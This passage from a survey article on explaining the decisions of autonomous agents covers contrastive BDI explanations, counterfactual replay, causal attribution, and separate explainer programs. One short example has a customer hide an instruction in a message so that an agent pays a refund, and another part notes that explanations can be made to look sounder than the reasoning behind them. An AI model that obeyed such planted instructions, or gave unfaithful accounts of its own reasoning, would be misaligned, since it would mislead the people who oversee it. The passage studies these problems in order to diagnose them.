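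| V: kitchen coffee preferred to shop coffee | No | It bears on the choice between kitchen, office and shop |

Two factors remain, and the agent can answer that it had its own card and preferred it to its colleague's.

The filter also drops the preconditions of every action before X. Winikoff justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. If someone asks about X, it is presumably the first thing that surprised them, so they do not need an explanation of what came before.

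How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop, the lowest goal above both is now "get coffee", at the top of the tree. The two goals between "get coffee" and the agent's own card, getting kitchen coffee and getting a staff card, are not above the trip to the shop. The rules therefore keep all six factors, including the preference between the two cards, which has nothing to do with the shop.

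The same thing happens in this example if the person names no foil. Winikoff's software then checks every valid foil, meaning any action that could have started a different option at some choice above X, and keeps a factor if it belongs in the answer for at least one of them. The valid foils are getting the colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. Going to the shop is enough to keep all six factors, so the answer is as long as the full explanation. This limits robots that have to answer ordinary questions, because most of the why-questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' household study named no foil.

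### Finding the event that ruled out the alternative

Winikoff's method gives the conditions behind a choice, but a teammate may also want to know when an alternative stopped being possible. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, searches the trace for that moment. In their example, an owner asks a household robot for a beer. The robot goes to the fridge and then orders five beers online, and the owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge.

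The software first finds the plan that led to the order. It then looks through the robot's plans for one that contains the foil, getting a beer, and lists the conditions that plan has but the real one lacks. The condition that failed was that beer was available in the fridge. Finally, the software searches backwards from the moment the robot selected the real plan to the last event that made this condition false. In that event, the robot reached the fridge and removed its belief that there was beer inside. The owner learns that the fridge had no beer and that the robot found this out only on arrival.

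If several plans contain the foil, the software picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the real plan, on the assumption that the person had a similar situation in mind. Davies and Esfandiari concede that this misses foils that branched off earlier. For example, the owner might have meant that the robot should have ordered beer yesterday. The method suits cases where something ruled the foil out. If the fridge had been full and the robot had ordered beer anyway, a valuing would explain its choice between the two available plans better than an event would.

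Sometimes the person doesn't know what foil they have in mind, only that the robot's behaviour was wrong for the situation as they saw it. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren let the person and the agent reveal their versions of events piece by piece until they find where the two differ. This can uncover a false belief on either side. Davies and Esfandiari object that the person may have to ask many questions before reaching the relevant entry in the trace.

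### How much shorter the answers are

A foil can only remove factors from Winikoff's explanations, so a contrastive explanation is never longer than the full one. To measure how much shorter it is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and between two and five branches below each goal. He based these numbers on an existing tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, the software generated a run in which the agent performed that action, then compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

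The larger the full explanation, the more the contrastive one shortened it. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size however long the full one became. Explanations with a foil were also much shorter for two trees that Winikoff took from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a delivery system.

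These comparisons all use a named foil, so they provide little evidence about the many questions that lack one. The conditions in the random trees were also arbitrary labels, so the test could count the remaining factors but not show whether they were the ones a person would need.

### Whether people preferred the shorter answers

Winikoff then ran an online study with people recruited through the platform Prolific. Of the 161 responses, he removed 30 from people who had failed at least one attention check and another 27 from people whose answers to two sets of questions about trust did not agree. The remaining 104 participants were in three groups of about 35. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations and one saw none.

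Everyone read about two systems, the pancake robot and an unmanned aircraft that helps with search and rescue. Each system had three scenarios, which described the situation, what the system did and, for two of the groups, why. Software generated the explanations, and a person put them into English. For example, when the robot had no mixer and stirred the ingredients by hand, the full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was only that it did not have a mixer.

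Participants rated their trust in each system and judged whether it had done what it should in each scenario. At the end, all three groups saw both kinds of explanation side by side and chose between them.

| What the system did | Explanation people preferred | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
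| Robot mixed by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Aircraft flew towards a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Aircraft handed over supplies | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| Aircraft flew to the depot | No clear preference | No significant difference |

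Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the aircraft. With full explanations the medians were 3.0 and 3.17 (the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system). People who saw no explanation were in between, at 3.33 and 3.5, and did not differ significantly from either group. Trust in the particular system also correlated with general trust in technology, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the aircraft.

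The two groups that saw explanations rated them about equally for quality and level of detail. Contrastive explanations made people feel they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). With six tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. In the same two scenarios, participants preferred the full explanation when they compared it with the contrastive one. Participants' preferences would therefore have been a poor guide to how the explanations affected their judgement.

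Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust when they are too long or complex. The wording may also have reduced trust. The aircraft flew to the charging station after accepting a request to guide a rescuer, yet its full explanation included the statement that it had received no new requests, which a reader could take for a mistake. When the aircraft was delivering supplies, the full explanations mentioned a task to guide the rescuer, and the contrastive ones did not. These oddities might account for part of the difference in trust in the aircraft, but they don't explain the result for the spatula, where the full explanation contained nothing odd.

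The preference for full explanations in those two scenarios probably has more to do with the foils. Winikoff notes that the contrastive explanation for the spatula, "I did this because I have a spatula", answered why the robot hadn't tossed the pancake. Someone who had never thought of tossing it would have wanted to hear that the first side was done, but the filter had removed that reason. The charging scenario has the same problem. The software compared flying to the station with charging the battery, and gave as the reason that the aircraft was not yet at the station. Most people would have wondered why the aircraft wasn't guiding the rescuer, but the filter had removed the reason that its battery was low.

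An earlier survey also suggests that the 2026 study did not test the method at its best. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and that single-factor explanations were too short. None of the explanations in the 2026 study included a valuing, and the contrastive explanation had only one factor in four of the six scenarios.

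Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust in them was appropriate. The study can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a system that had acted wrongly.

### What makes these reasons faithful

When the rover decides whether to use its plan for driving to C, its software looks up the belief about the obstacle, and the trace records this test. If the belief had been absent, the test would have failed and the rover could not have used the plan. The explanation is faithful because it is drawn from the items the program used to decide, not from a later interpretation of the rover's behaviour.

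An explainer can lose this advantage if it relies on a general description of the agent instead of its actual run. A goal-plan tree might have one node for taking a radiation reading, although the rover takes twenty readings in an afternoon and holds different beliefs each time. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore attaches a time to every factor and works from the plans as the agent ran them, with the actual places and values filled in. A cleaning robot can then explain why it picked up a particular piece of rubbish by giving its beliefs and goals at that moment. The software ignores built-in actions unless someone has specified what they require and change, so an explanation may leave something out.

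Valuings have weaker support than beliefs and desires. When the trace shows that the agent went to the kitchen but could have gone to the shop, the software infers that the agent preferred the kitchen. The choice is the only evidence for the preference that is supposed to explain it. Winikoff points out that designers can add the effects of each option to the tree, such as its cost or the quality of the coffee, and the agent can then explain why it preferred one. In a language like Gwendolen, which by default takes the first usable plan in the program, the "preference" may reflect only the order in which the programmer wrote the plans. The ordered type of choice in Winikoff's trees represents this more accurately. The explanation for that choice then contains no valuings, only the conditions that ruled out options higher on the list.

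The chain of reasons also ends, either at a perception or at a plan. When the operator asks why the rover believed there was an obstacle, the why function can only return that the rover perceived one. On the wet floor this answer is faithful, but it doesn't reveal the vision software's mistake. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend using neural networks only for narrower jobs, such as classifying images, and leaving the main decisions to a belief-desire-intention agent. That keeps the choice of route readable, but perception errors still occur inside networks that nobody can read. When the chain ends at a plan, the trace shows that the rover followed a rule about its distance from the drums, but, as with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the reason for the rule may be known only to the people who wrote it.

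If a trained network chose the route, the software would have no stored condition to test, and so no test to log. Someone could still draw a goal-plan tree that fits the network's usual behaviour and apply Winikoff's rules to it. The resulting explanations would look just like the coffee agent's, but they could be false because the network would not have used the tree to decide.

Some newer agents combine the two approaches by having a language model write plans that a belief-desire-intention program carries out. *AgentSpeaX* warns that this may make decisions harder to trace, because such plans lack a stable structure. A trace could show which plan the agent followed and which beliefs made that plan applicable, but not why the language model wrote it.

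## Replaying a decision under changed conditions

Nobody can read the reason for the rover's turn in its trained network, but an engineer with a copy of the network can run it again on the sensor readings from that moment, with the pallet removed. If the network's output is now to drive on to B, the turn depended on the pallet. This method, called counterfactual replay, runs a past decision again with something changed to see whether the choice changes, and it requires only black-box access to the network.

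### Removing one thing at a time

Johnson used this method in 1994 in Debrief, the program that answered questions for his simulated fighter pilot. In one mission, the pilot picks up an unknown aircraft on radar while on patrol. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. Afterwards, a user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

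Debrief first reconstructs the situation in which the pilot made that decision. During the mission, it stored each decision that programmers had marked as explainable, along with whatever had changed in the pilot's memory since the previous stored decision. A typical mission produced several hundred entries, whereas a list of every rule that fired would have had more than 6,000.

Debrief then loads the situation into a copy of the pilot's decision process, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checks that the copy makes the same choice. The check can fail because the pilot may have changed its memory before Debrief saves it. In that case, Debrief also recalls the preceding situation and looks for a combination of the two that reproduces the decision.

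Next, Debrief removes one attribute of the situation and runs the decision again. If the copy does something else, the attribute mattered. If that attribute has parts, Debrief tests each of them the same way. Debrief used seven simulated variants to explain the weapons decision. Two showed that the enemy aircraft was relevant, and five showed which facts about it mattered, such as that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief can also report what the copy did instead, for example that under slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown towards the enemy aircraft to reduce the distance.

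Seven variants were enough because Soar, the software on which the pilot runs, saves the result of each simulation as a new rule. The first run produces a rule that the pilot will use its weapons whenever certain features are present. If Debrief then removes a feature that isn't in the rule, the rule still applies and no new simulation is needed. Debrief cannot look up the features directly because a Soar program cannot read its own rules. The saved rules also let Debrief explain similar decisions in later missions with fewer experiments, although Johnson had not yet measured how much work this saved.

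Debrief may miss a reason that depends on something being absent. If the simulated pilot fired partly because no friendly aircraft was nearby, there may be nothing in its memory for Debrief to remove. Programmers can avoid this problem by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief and found its explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They often wanted to know why the simulated pilot believed something, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. He reports no measurements from these sessions.

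The same method works on a trained network. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, applied it to PlanT 2.0, a neural network that plans a simulated car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. In more than 80,000 scenes, they deleted each object in turn and compared the new plan with the original. Even listing the same objects in a different order changed the plan, so they first measured how large those meaningless changes were. They then gave each object a score:

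R = the larger of (change in planned speed ÷ 2.0 m/s) and (average shift of planned path ÷ 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. The two divisors are the 99th percentiles of the changes caused by reordering. If deleting a car raises the planned speed by 3 m/s, its R is at least 1.5, so it is relevant. A car that changes the speed by 1 m/s and barely shifts the path doesn't count as relevant, even if its effect is real.

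Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used these scores to check the popular shortcut of reading the network's attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much information flows from each input. The weights identified the relevant objects fairly well on straight single-lane roads. They were less accurate on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where they missed objects that had changed the plan and flagged objects that had not.

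### Comparing many simulated outcomes

Many of the reasons for a decision in traffic are about what other vehicles are doing, and an explainer cannot delete "the car ahead is slowing down" as easily as it can delete a parked car. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA that simulates many ways events could have gone and looks for what goes together with the action. In their main example, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and begins to slow down. The car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA works as follows:

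1. It rolls the situation back to a moment before the lane change.
2. From there, it runs a simulator forward 100 times. In each run, the other vehicles get goals and routes drawn at random from the planner's predictions, and the car plans its own response.
3. It notes whether the car changed lanes in each run and how the trip went, including the time taken, the acceleration and any collision.
4. It describes the vehicles' behaviour with yes-or-no features such as "slower than us" or "decelerates", separately for the periods before and after the start of the lane change.
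5. It fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature a weight, to predict from the features whether the car changed lanes. It ranks the features by weight and treats the top ones as causes.

CEMA finds the purpose of the action with a subtraction. For each measure of how the trip went, it calculates

effect = average in runs with the lane change − average in runs without it

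In the example, the largest difference was in the time to reach the destination, so CEMA answers that changing lanes will reduce that time. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other vehicle will be slower. A later study, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), found that people often explain the behavior of self-driving cars in terms of goals and beliefs, which supports including purposes in explanations.

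Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four driving scenarios, and the causes it identified agreed with experts' explanations. They then added more vehicles. With 20 in the lane-change scenario, there were 180 features, most of them irrelevant, but CEMA still ranked the same causes highest. It also found the right causes when they used far fewer than 100 runs or made the predictions about other drivers less accurate.

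These are good results for a planner that suits the method. The experts were the researchers who had built the planner, two of whom also worked on CEMA, and the simulator used the planner's own predictions. The planner chooses by searching through named manoeuvres, so the tests don't show how well CEMA would explain a trained network. The ranking is also based on correlation, so if a vehicle nearly always slows down when it is about to turn right, the regression provides little basis for telling whether the car responded to the slowing or to the coming turn.

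Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 members of the public to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the best of the human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, the difference was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

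Half of the 200 participants answered questions about trust before seeing any explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust averaged 1.53 in the first group and was 0.11 points higher in the second, but the second group had seen both kinds of explanation, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. People who liked CEMA's explanations more also reported more trust. The researchers take this as a sign that CEMA's explanations may raise trust, but people who already trust self-driving cars might also rate explanations of them more generously.

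### Language models that run the experiments

CEMA varies everything at random, whereas an investigator would usually choose each experiment in light of the last result. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the experiments this way. The model can have a driving simulator remove a vehicle, add one, change a vehicle's behaviour from a certain time, or report what a vehicle was doing. It reads the result, drafts an explanation and chooses another experiment, for up to ten rounds. Asked why a car had moved left, one model had the simulator remove the vehicle that was merging into the car's lane. The car then no longer needed to avoid anything, and the model reported this as evidence.

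The researchers tested five language models on ten scenarios, with and without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of each explanation against an expert's account. It also tried to predict the car's goal and next action, choosing each from four options. With no explanation, it got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Correctness out of 5, without → with simulator | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
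|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model with AXIS, but the comparison was biased in its favour. For each question, the researchers used the explanation from the round that the judge had scored highest, while the model on its own had one attempt. A passenger would have no judge to pick the best explanation. Predictions of the next action got worse for three of the five models, and the evaluation involved no human participants. The models also investigated poorly at times. For example, Llama sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle late in the process and then based its whole explanation on that result.

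Other recent work adapts replay to different systems. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) covers robots that follow a behaviour tree, a readable diagram of conditions and actions. It builds a causal model from the tree and searches it for changes that would have led to another action, quickly enough to answer questions in real time. *MACIE* (2025) measures one agent's contribution to a team by replacing all of its actions with those of a baseline policy, letting the other agents react, and averaging the outcome over many runs.

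### When either of two causes would have been enough

Suppose Waypoint C has a charger and the rover's battery was low when it reached the obstacle. Either the obstacle or the low battery alone would have sent it to C.

| Obstacle | Low battery | Where the rover goes |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | C |
| Removed | Present | C |
| Present | Removed | C |
| Removed | Removed | B |

The system still turns when the decision is replayed with only the obstacle removed, or with only the battery charged. An explainer that tests one factor at a time would therefore rule out both and have no explanation for the turn.

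The remedy is to test combinations of factors. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two kinds of explanation that these tests can give. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of factors that produces the outcome when all other factors are removed. The rover's turn has two of these, the obstacle alone and the low battery alone. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the outcome, and here it contains both factors. An engineer can therefore reproduce the turn with either factor, but an operator who wants the rover to reach B must have the pallet moved and the battery charged.

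In one example, a simulated car steered by a neural network crashes into one of several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore does not prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does.

Philosophy and computer science define causation in ways that deal with the problem similarly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines a cause as something without which the outcome would not have occurred, possibly with some other facts held as they were. The cause may be a set of events, as with the rover, but it must contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, dropping a match and sneezing could together count as the cause of a forest fire.

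Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because n factors that can each be present or absent give 2^n variants. Ten factors give 1,024 variants and twenty give 1,048,576. At one second per run, twenty factors would take about 12 days and thirty would take 34 years. Testing only single factors and pairs takes 210 runs for twenty factors. This would solve the rover's case, but it would miss three causes that were each enough to produce the decision alone.

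A faster method needs only one run per factor. It removes the factors in turn and leaves each one out if the decision stays the same, but the resulting explanation can depend on the order. If the explainer removes the obstacle first, the rover still turns, so the explanation names only the battery. If it removes the battery first, the explanation names only the obstacle. Yaacov and colleagues instead estimate how much responsibility each factor has and use that to guide the search for a necessary explanation.

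CEMA's random sampling also helps because it changes many factors at once. If half the simulated runs have an obstacle and half have a low battery, independently of each other, the rover turns in every run with an obstacle but in only half of those without one. The same holds for a low battery, so both factors correlate with the turn. But if each is present in 90% of runs, only about one run in a hundred has neither, and the correlations are easy to miss.

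The opposite problem occurs when two causes were both needed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a language-model agent that fails only if two of its steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so testing them separately makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, which averages the difference a factor makes over every order in which the factors could be added. In the rover's case, adding the obstacle changes the outcome if it comes first but not if it comes second, so the obstacle and the battery each get a share of one half. The exact calculation again requires testing every combination, so Shah samples random orders. In an artificial test where the true total was 0.91, split equally between two steps, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases.

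Assigning each factor a half share also doesn't distinguish a real tie from a case where the software never checked the battery. If it checked for obstacles first and stopped there, the obstacle alone caused the turn. A readable trace would show this, but an external test would give the same four results either way.

### Situations the system has never met

Changing a situation can create one that would never occur. When Debrief removed an attribute, the simulated pilot often inferred it again, so Debrief had to check whether deleted attributes had returned. Other removals left the pilot unable to continue, and Debrief had to distinguish these failures from the normal pauses in the pilot's problem-solving.

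Replaying a decision through a neural network can fail without any visible sign, because the network produces an action for any input, however strange. Suppose the engineer covers the pallet in the rover's camera image with a grey rectangle. The network has never seen a grey rectangle in a corridor and may steer around it. If it does, she would conclude that the pallet had nothing to do with the turn, when the rover had avoided the pallet in the original run and the rectangle in the replay.

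*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) masked objects in driving scenes and gave the scenes to models that process both images and text. The models changed their decisions about equally often whether or not the masked object was a cause of the right decision, while people changed theirs only when it was. The masks themselves may partly explain this result by disrupting the models' decisions, but the models may also have been relying on the wrong objects. Masking alone cannot separate these explanations.

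Deleting a whole object from a simulated scene, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did, leaves no patch behind, but it can still produce an odd scene. If the explainer deletes a stopped car but keeps the queue behind it, the other cars are waiting for no reason. A planner trained on ordinary traffic may respond to that queue in a way that reveals little about its original choice.

One solution is to use only variants that could happen, such as a photograph of the same corridor without the pallet. CEMA similarly draws the other vehicles' behaviour from predictions. However, a possible route sometimes has a predicted probability so low that the 100 runs might never include it. CEMA therefore adds 0.1 to every probability and rescales. If a vehicle has three possible routes and the model assigns one of them zero probability, that route will appear in about 8% of runs. The sample covers more alternatives,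 but it also includes more behaviour with a predicted probability near zero. In CEMA's tests, the ranking of causes hardly changed as the researchers increased this adjustment.

Finding realistic variants is harder for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A common approach is to search for a similar situation in which the policy would act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) states that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

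### What a replay requires

To replay a decision, an investigator needs a copy of the same version of the system that made it, and the copy must be unable to affect anything outside the test. Otherwise, an agent that pays refunds would pay them again. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by using imitation tools.

The investigator also has to restore the situation exactly. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this for language-model agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. The software repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte before it changes anything. This is possible because the shop is a program with no randomness. For the rover, someone would have to build a simulator of the waste store that includes whatever caused the turn. If the simulated floor never reflects light, no replay will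 reproduce the error on the wet floor.

Randomness is the remaining difficulty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a true counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular episode, rather than what usually happens. To work that out, the investigator has to keep every chance event as it was and change one thing. CEMA randomly picks new intentions for the other drivers in each run, so its answers are about situations like the one the passenger saw, rather than that exact one.

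Even repeating a language model's decision can be difficult. Shah points out that models running on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because the servers process requests in batches of varying size. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeats its output exactly. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that step, and attributes any later difference to the missing document. That inference is safe only if the agent would have repeated the original run with the document left in.

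Random choices also make it harder to tell which step went wrong. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a message, and an agent looks up the order, decides to give a refund and then pays it. Repeating the run from the lookup also repeats the decision, which may come out differently, so the harmless lookup appears to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes how often the run goes wrong. In this example, that step is the decision to refund, because the outcome is already settled when the agent makes the payment. For a similar reason, *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the information the agent had at a single decision instead of rerunning the whole task.

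Canale and Soulis asked a second language model to find the mistake in a failed run and supply one replacement action. The original agent then continued from that point five times with the replacement and five times with its original action, which served as a placebo to control for luck. The score was the difference between the two success rates. They discarded runs whose outcome was unstable when repeated, which left 103 of 143. On the 62 failures among these, the best of 13 language models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

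A successful repair shows where someone could still have saved the run, which may be several steps away from the original mistake. If the agent misreads the refund policy at step 10 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting the payment repairs the run without revealing the misreading.

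## Giving the task of explanation to a separate program

Debrief ran inside the software of the simulated pilot whose decisions it explained. This gave Debrief direct access to the pilot's reasoning, but also hindered the pilot's performance and limited Debrief to agents built on Soar. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt wanted an explainer that could serve many kinds of simulated soldiers and pilots, so *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006) splits the work between one program that carries out the mission and another that observes it and answers the user's questions.

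Taylor and colleagues built the explainer as an extension of VISTA, an existing toolkit for displaying what agents like the pilot are doing. The explainer has no access to the pilot's decision process, so it reconstructs the situation from a trace of the pilot's perceptions, goals and actions. The team accepted that this put the explainer further from the pilot's reasons than Debrief had been.

### What the explainer draws on

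An earlier study had collected the questions that users asked about a simulated pilot, and a trace alone could not answer all of them. It might show that the pilot had adopted the goal of intercepting an aircraft, but not the rationale for choosing that goal. The explainer therefore combines five sources of knowledge:

| Source | What it contains | Example from air combat |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trace | Data taken directly from the pilot program | The pilot is now pursuing the intercept goal |
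| Design rationale | How the designers organised the pilot's goals and processes, and why | Intercepting is part of carrying out the mission and has certain preconditions |
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the pilot's world, whatever the pilot's design | A Sparrow is an air-to-air missile with a maximum range |
| Display knowledge | What is on the user's screen, and what it represents | This icon on the radar is an enemy aircraft |
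| Explanation knowledge | How to build an answer and present it | A summary of an object appears as text with links |

VISTA makes assumptions about the form of this knowledge, but people have to supply most of the content for each new application. The design rationale is meant to provide what MYCIN's rules left out, which it can do only because the pilot's designers knew why they built it as they did.

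### From a click to an answer

When the user pauses a recording of the mission, the explainer summarizes what the pilot is doing, what it has perceived and which goals it is pursuing. She can then follow a link in the text or click on an object on the screen. Taylor and colleagues chose clicks partly to avoid the problems of interpreting typed English.

Suppose she clicks on the icon of an enemy aircraft. The explainer has an entry for that aircraft with properties such as bearing, range and altitude. It puts each property into a template to make a question, such as "What is the altitude of this contact?", and the answer is the current value. The entry also links to the goals that involve enemy aircraft, including inactive ones. If she moves the recording forward, the available questions change with the situation. She sees only questions that the explainer can answer, but she cannot ask about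 anything missing from the knowledge sources.

Clicking on a goal produces a fuller answer. For the intercept goal, the explainer gives the preconditions that led the pilot to adopt it, the larger goal it serves, the alternatives the pilot might have pursued and why it isn't pursuing them. The explainer gets the preconditions and the larger goal from the design rationale, since the trace shows only which goals the pilot has and what it perceives.

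Once the explainer has gathered the content, it plans how to present it. The plan consists of instructions such as displaying a text, highlighting an object or zooming out until an object is visible. Some instructions are specific to air combat, such as having VISTA draw the missile's launch region as a halo around the target when the question is about firing. The explainer takes the target's orientation from the trace and the missile's features from the domain knowledge. VISTA then draws everything on the screen. An engineer can change the presentation rules to suit other users without changing the pilot.

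### Checking a simulated pilot for errors

Taylor and colleagues tested the system on a job that people already did, which was to check whether a simulated pilot behaves correctly. They recruited six software testers and six engineers who programmed such agents. Half of each group used the full system, and the other half used a reduced version that showed roughly what testers normally saw, including positions, speeds, headings, weapons and routes.

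The participants read a description of a correct interception. They then watched three recordings in random order and answered questions about them. In one recording the pilot did everything right, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the interception earlier than its rules of engagement allowed.

Most participants judged a decision correctly with either version when it showed in the pilot's outward behaviour. The versions differed more when the behaviour did not reveal the decision. Sometimes the pilot took the right action, or nearly the right one, for the wrong reasons, and these errors were hard or impossible to see from outside. Most users of the full system detected errors much more consistently across the recordings. They also described the pilot's reasoning better and were more accurate about times and distances.

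An agent that does the right thing for a wrong reason will probably do the wrong thing when the situation changes, so a teammate would most want an explainer to reveal these errors. But the study is too small to show that VISTA reveals them reliably. Taylor and colleagues report the results in words, without scores, and each version had only six users. If all six users of the full system had caught an error and only two of the other six had, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison between testers and engineers is weaker still, because only three people from each occupation used each version. Taylor and colleagues found few differences between the occupations and suggested that the task was too simple to reveal them.

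Apart from the difference in explanations, the reduced version also lacked the enemy's range and bearing, the list of mission milestones and the pilot's current goals. Users of the full system may have been more accurate about distances because they could read them off the screen. They may have noticed wrong reasons because the display listed the pilot's goals, in which case a list of goals with no explainer might have helped just as much.

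### A log without reasons

Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso built a simpler explainer for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game, and described it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004). The trainee commands a company of about 120 simulated soldiers in a town and gives orders to platoons. Software breaks each order into smaller tasks for squads and teams. An order to clear a building becomes one task to secure the perimeter and another to assault the building, and the assault is then divided into a task for each floor and each room.

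During the mission, the software logs every shot and every time a unit or task is created or changed, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records. Afterwards, the trainee can replay the mission, click on one of his soldiers and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon: what its mission is, what the status of that mission is, how the platoon is organised, how many soldiers it has and how much ammunition is left. The explainer answers by filling in a sentence template from the log. For example, it might answer that the first squad is securing the perimeter while the second waits to begin the assault.

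With the five questions, the trainee can learn that his soldiers secure the perimeter before they assault the building, but not why they do it in that order. The task knowledge specifies the steps without their purpose, and the simulated soldiers carry them out by rote. Van Lent and colleagues considered writing a reason into every task, similar to VISTA's design rationale, but thought it would be too much work whenever somebody added or changed a task. They preferred the idea of having planning software derive the tasks from basic principles, because an explainer could then retrace the derivation to find the reasons.

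Although the log gave no reasons, it revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine and had not been apparent from watching the soldiers on the screen. Early versions of the explainer also covered squads and smaller teams, but the developers removed those answers, partly because they exposed this behaviour and partly to keep the trainee's attention on his platoons. Leaving the answers out makes sense in a tool for teaching doctrine, but an explainer's owner can make a system look sounder than it is by limiting the questions the explainer answers. A person checking the software, like the participants in the VISTA study, would have needed the missing answers.

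The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, but its results did not mention the explainer, so van Lent and colleagues had no evidence on whether the five answers helped trainees.

### Reasons without a log

Taylor and colleagues based their idea of reconstructing an explanation on REX, an explainer for expert systems. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argue that printed traces are much better suited to the engineers who maintain a system than to the people who use it. They also argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information to support the result.

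*A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) describes REX, which leaves the expert system unchanged. After the expert system finishes, REX builds a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion. It uses a body of knowledge separate from the expert system's, so the chain may differ from the one the expert system followed.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls the first of these chains the line of explanation and the second the line of reasoning. The explainer observes parts of the reasoning and looks for "plausible connections" between them. Wick compares this to how human experts explain themselves. They forget many details of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from related knowledge, such as textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why their explanations are so good. He would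 also let the explainer replace a strategy that is too complicated for the user with an easier one.

Such a replacement gives up faithfulness for clarity. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, by Kühn and Birk (1993), goes further and ignores the trace completely. Their program, RIETO, explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. It has the plan, a description of the part and a collection of rules that engineers took from textbooks, old cases and interviews with experts. When the user asks why the plan includes a certain setting, RIETO chooses a rule as follows:

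1. It collects every rule that draws a conclusion about that setting.
2. It keeps the rules whose conditions hold for this part.
3. Of these, it keeps the rules whose conclusions agree with the plan.
4. It presents the one that fits the case most closely.

In one session, a user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO replies that a square insert of that size is right for cuts with a medium chip section, and on request names the textbook the rule came from. It would give the same answer whether or not the planning program had used that rule.

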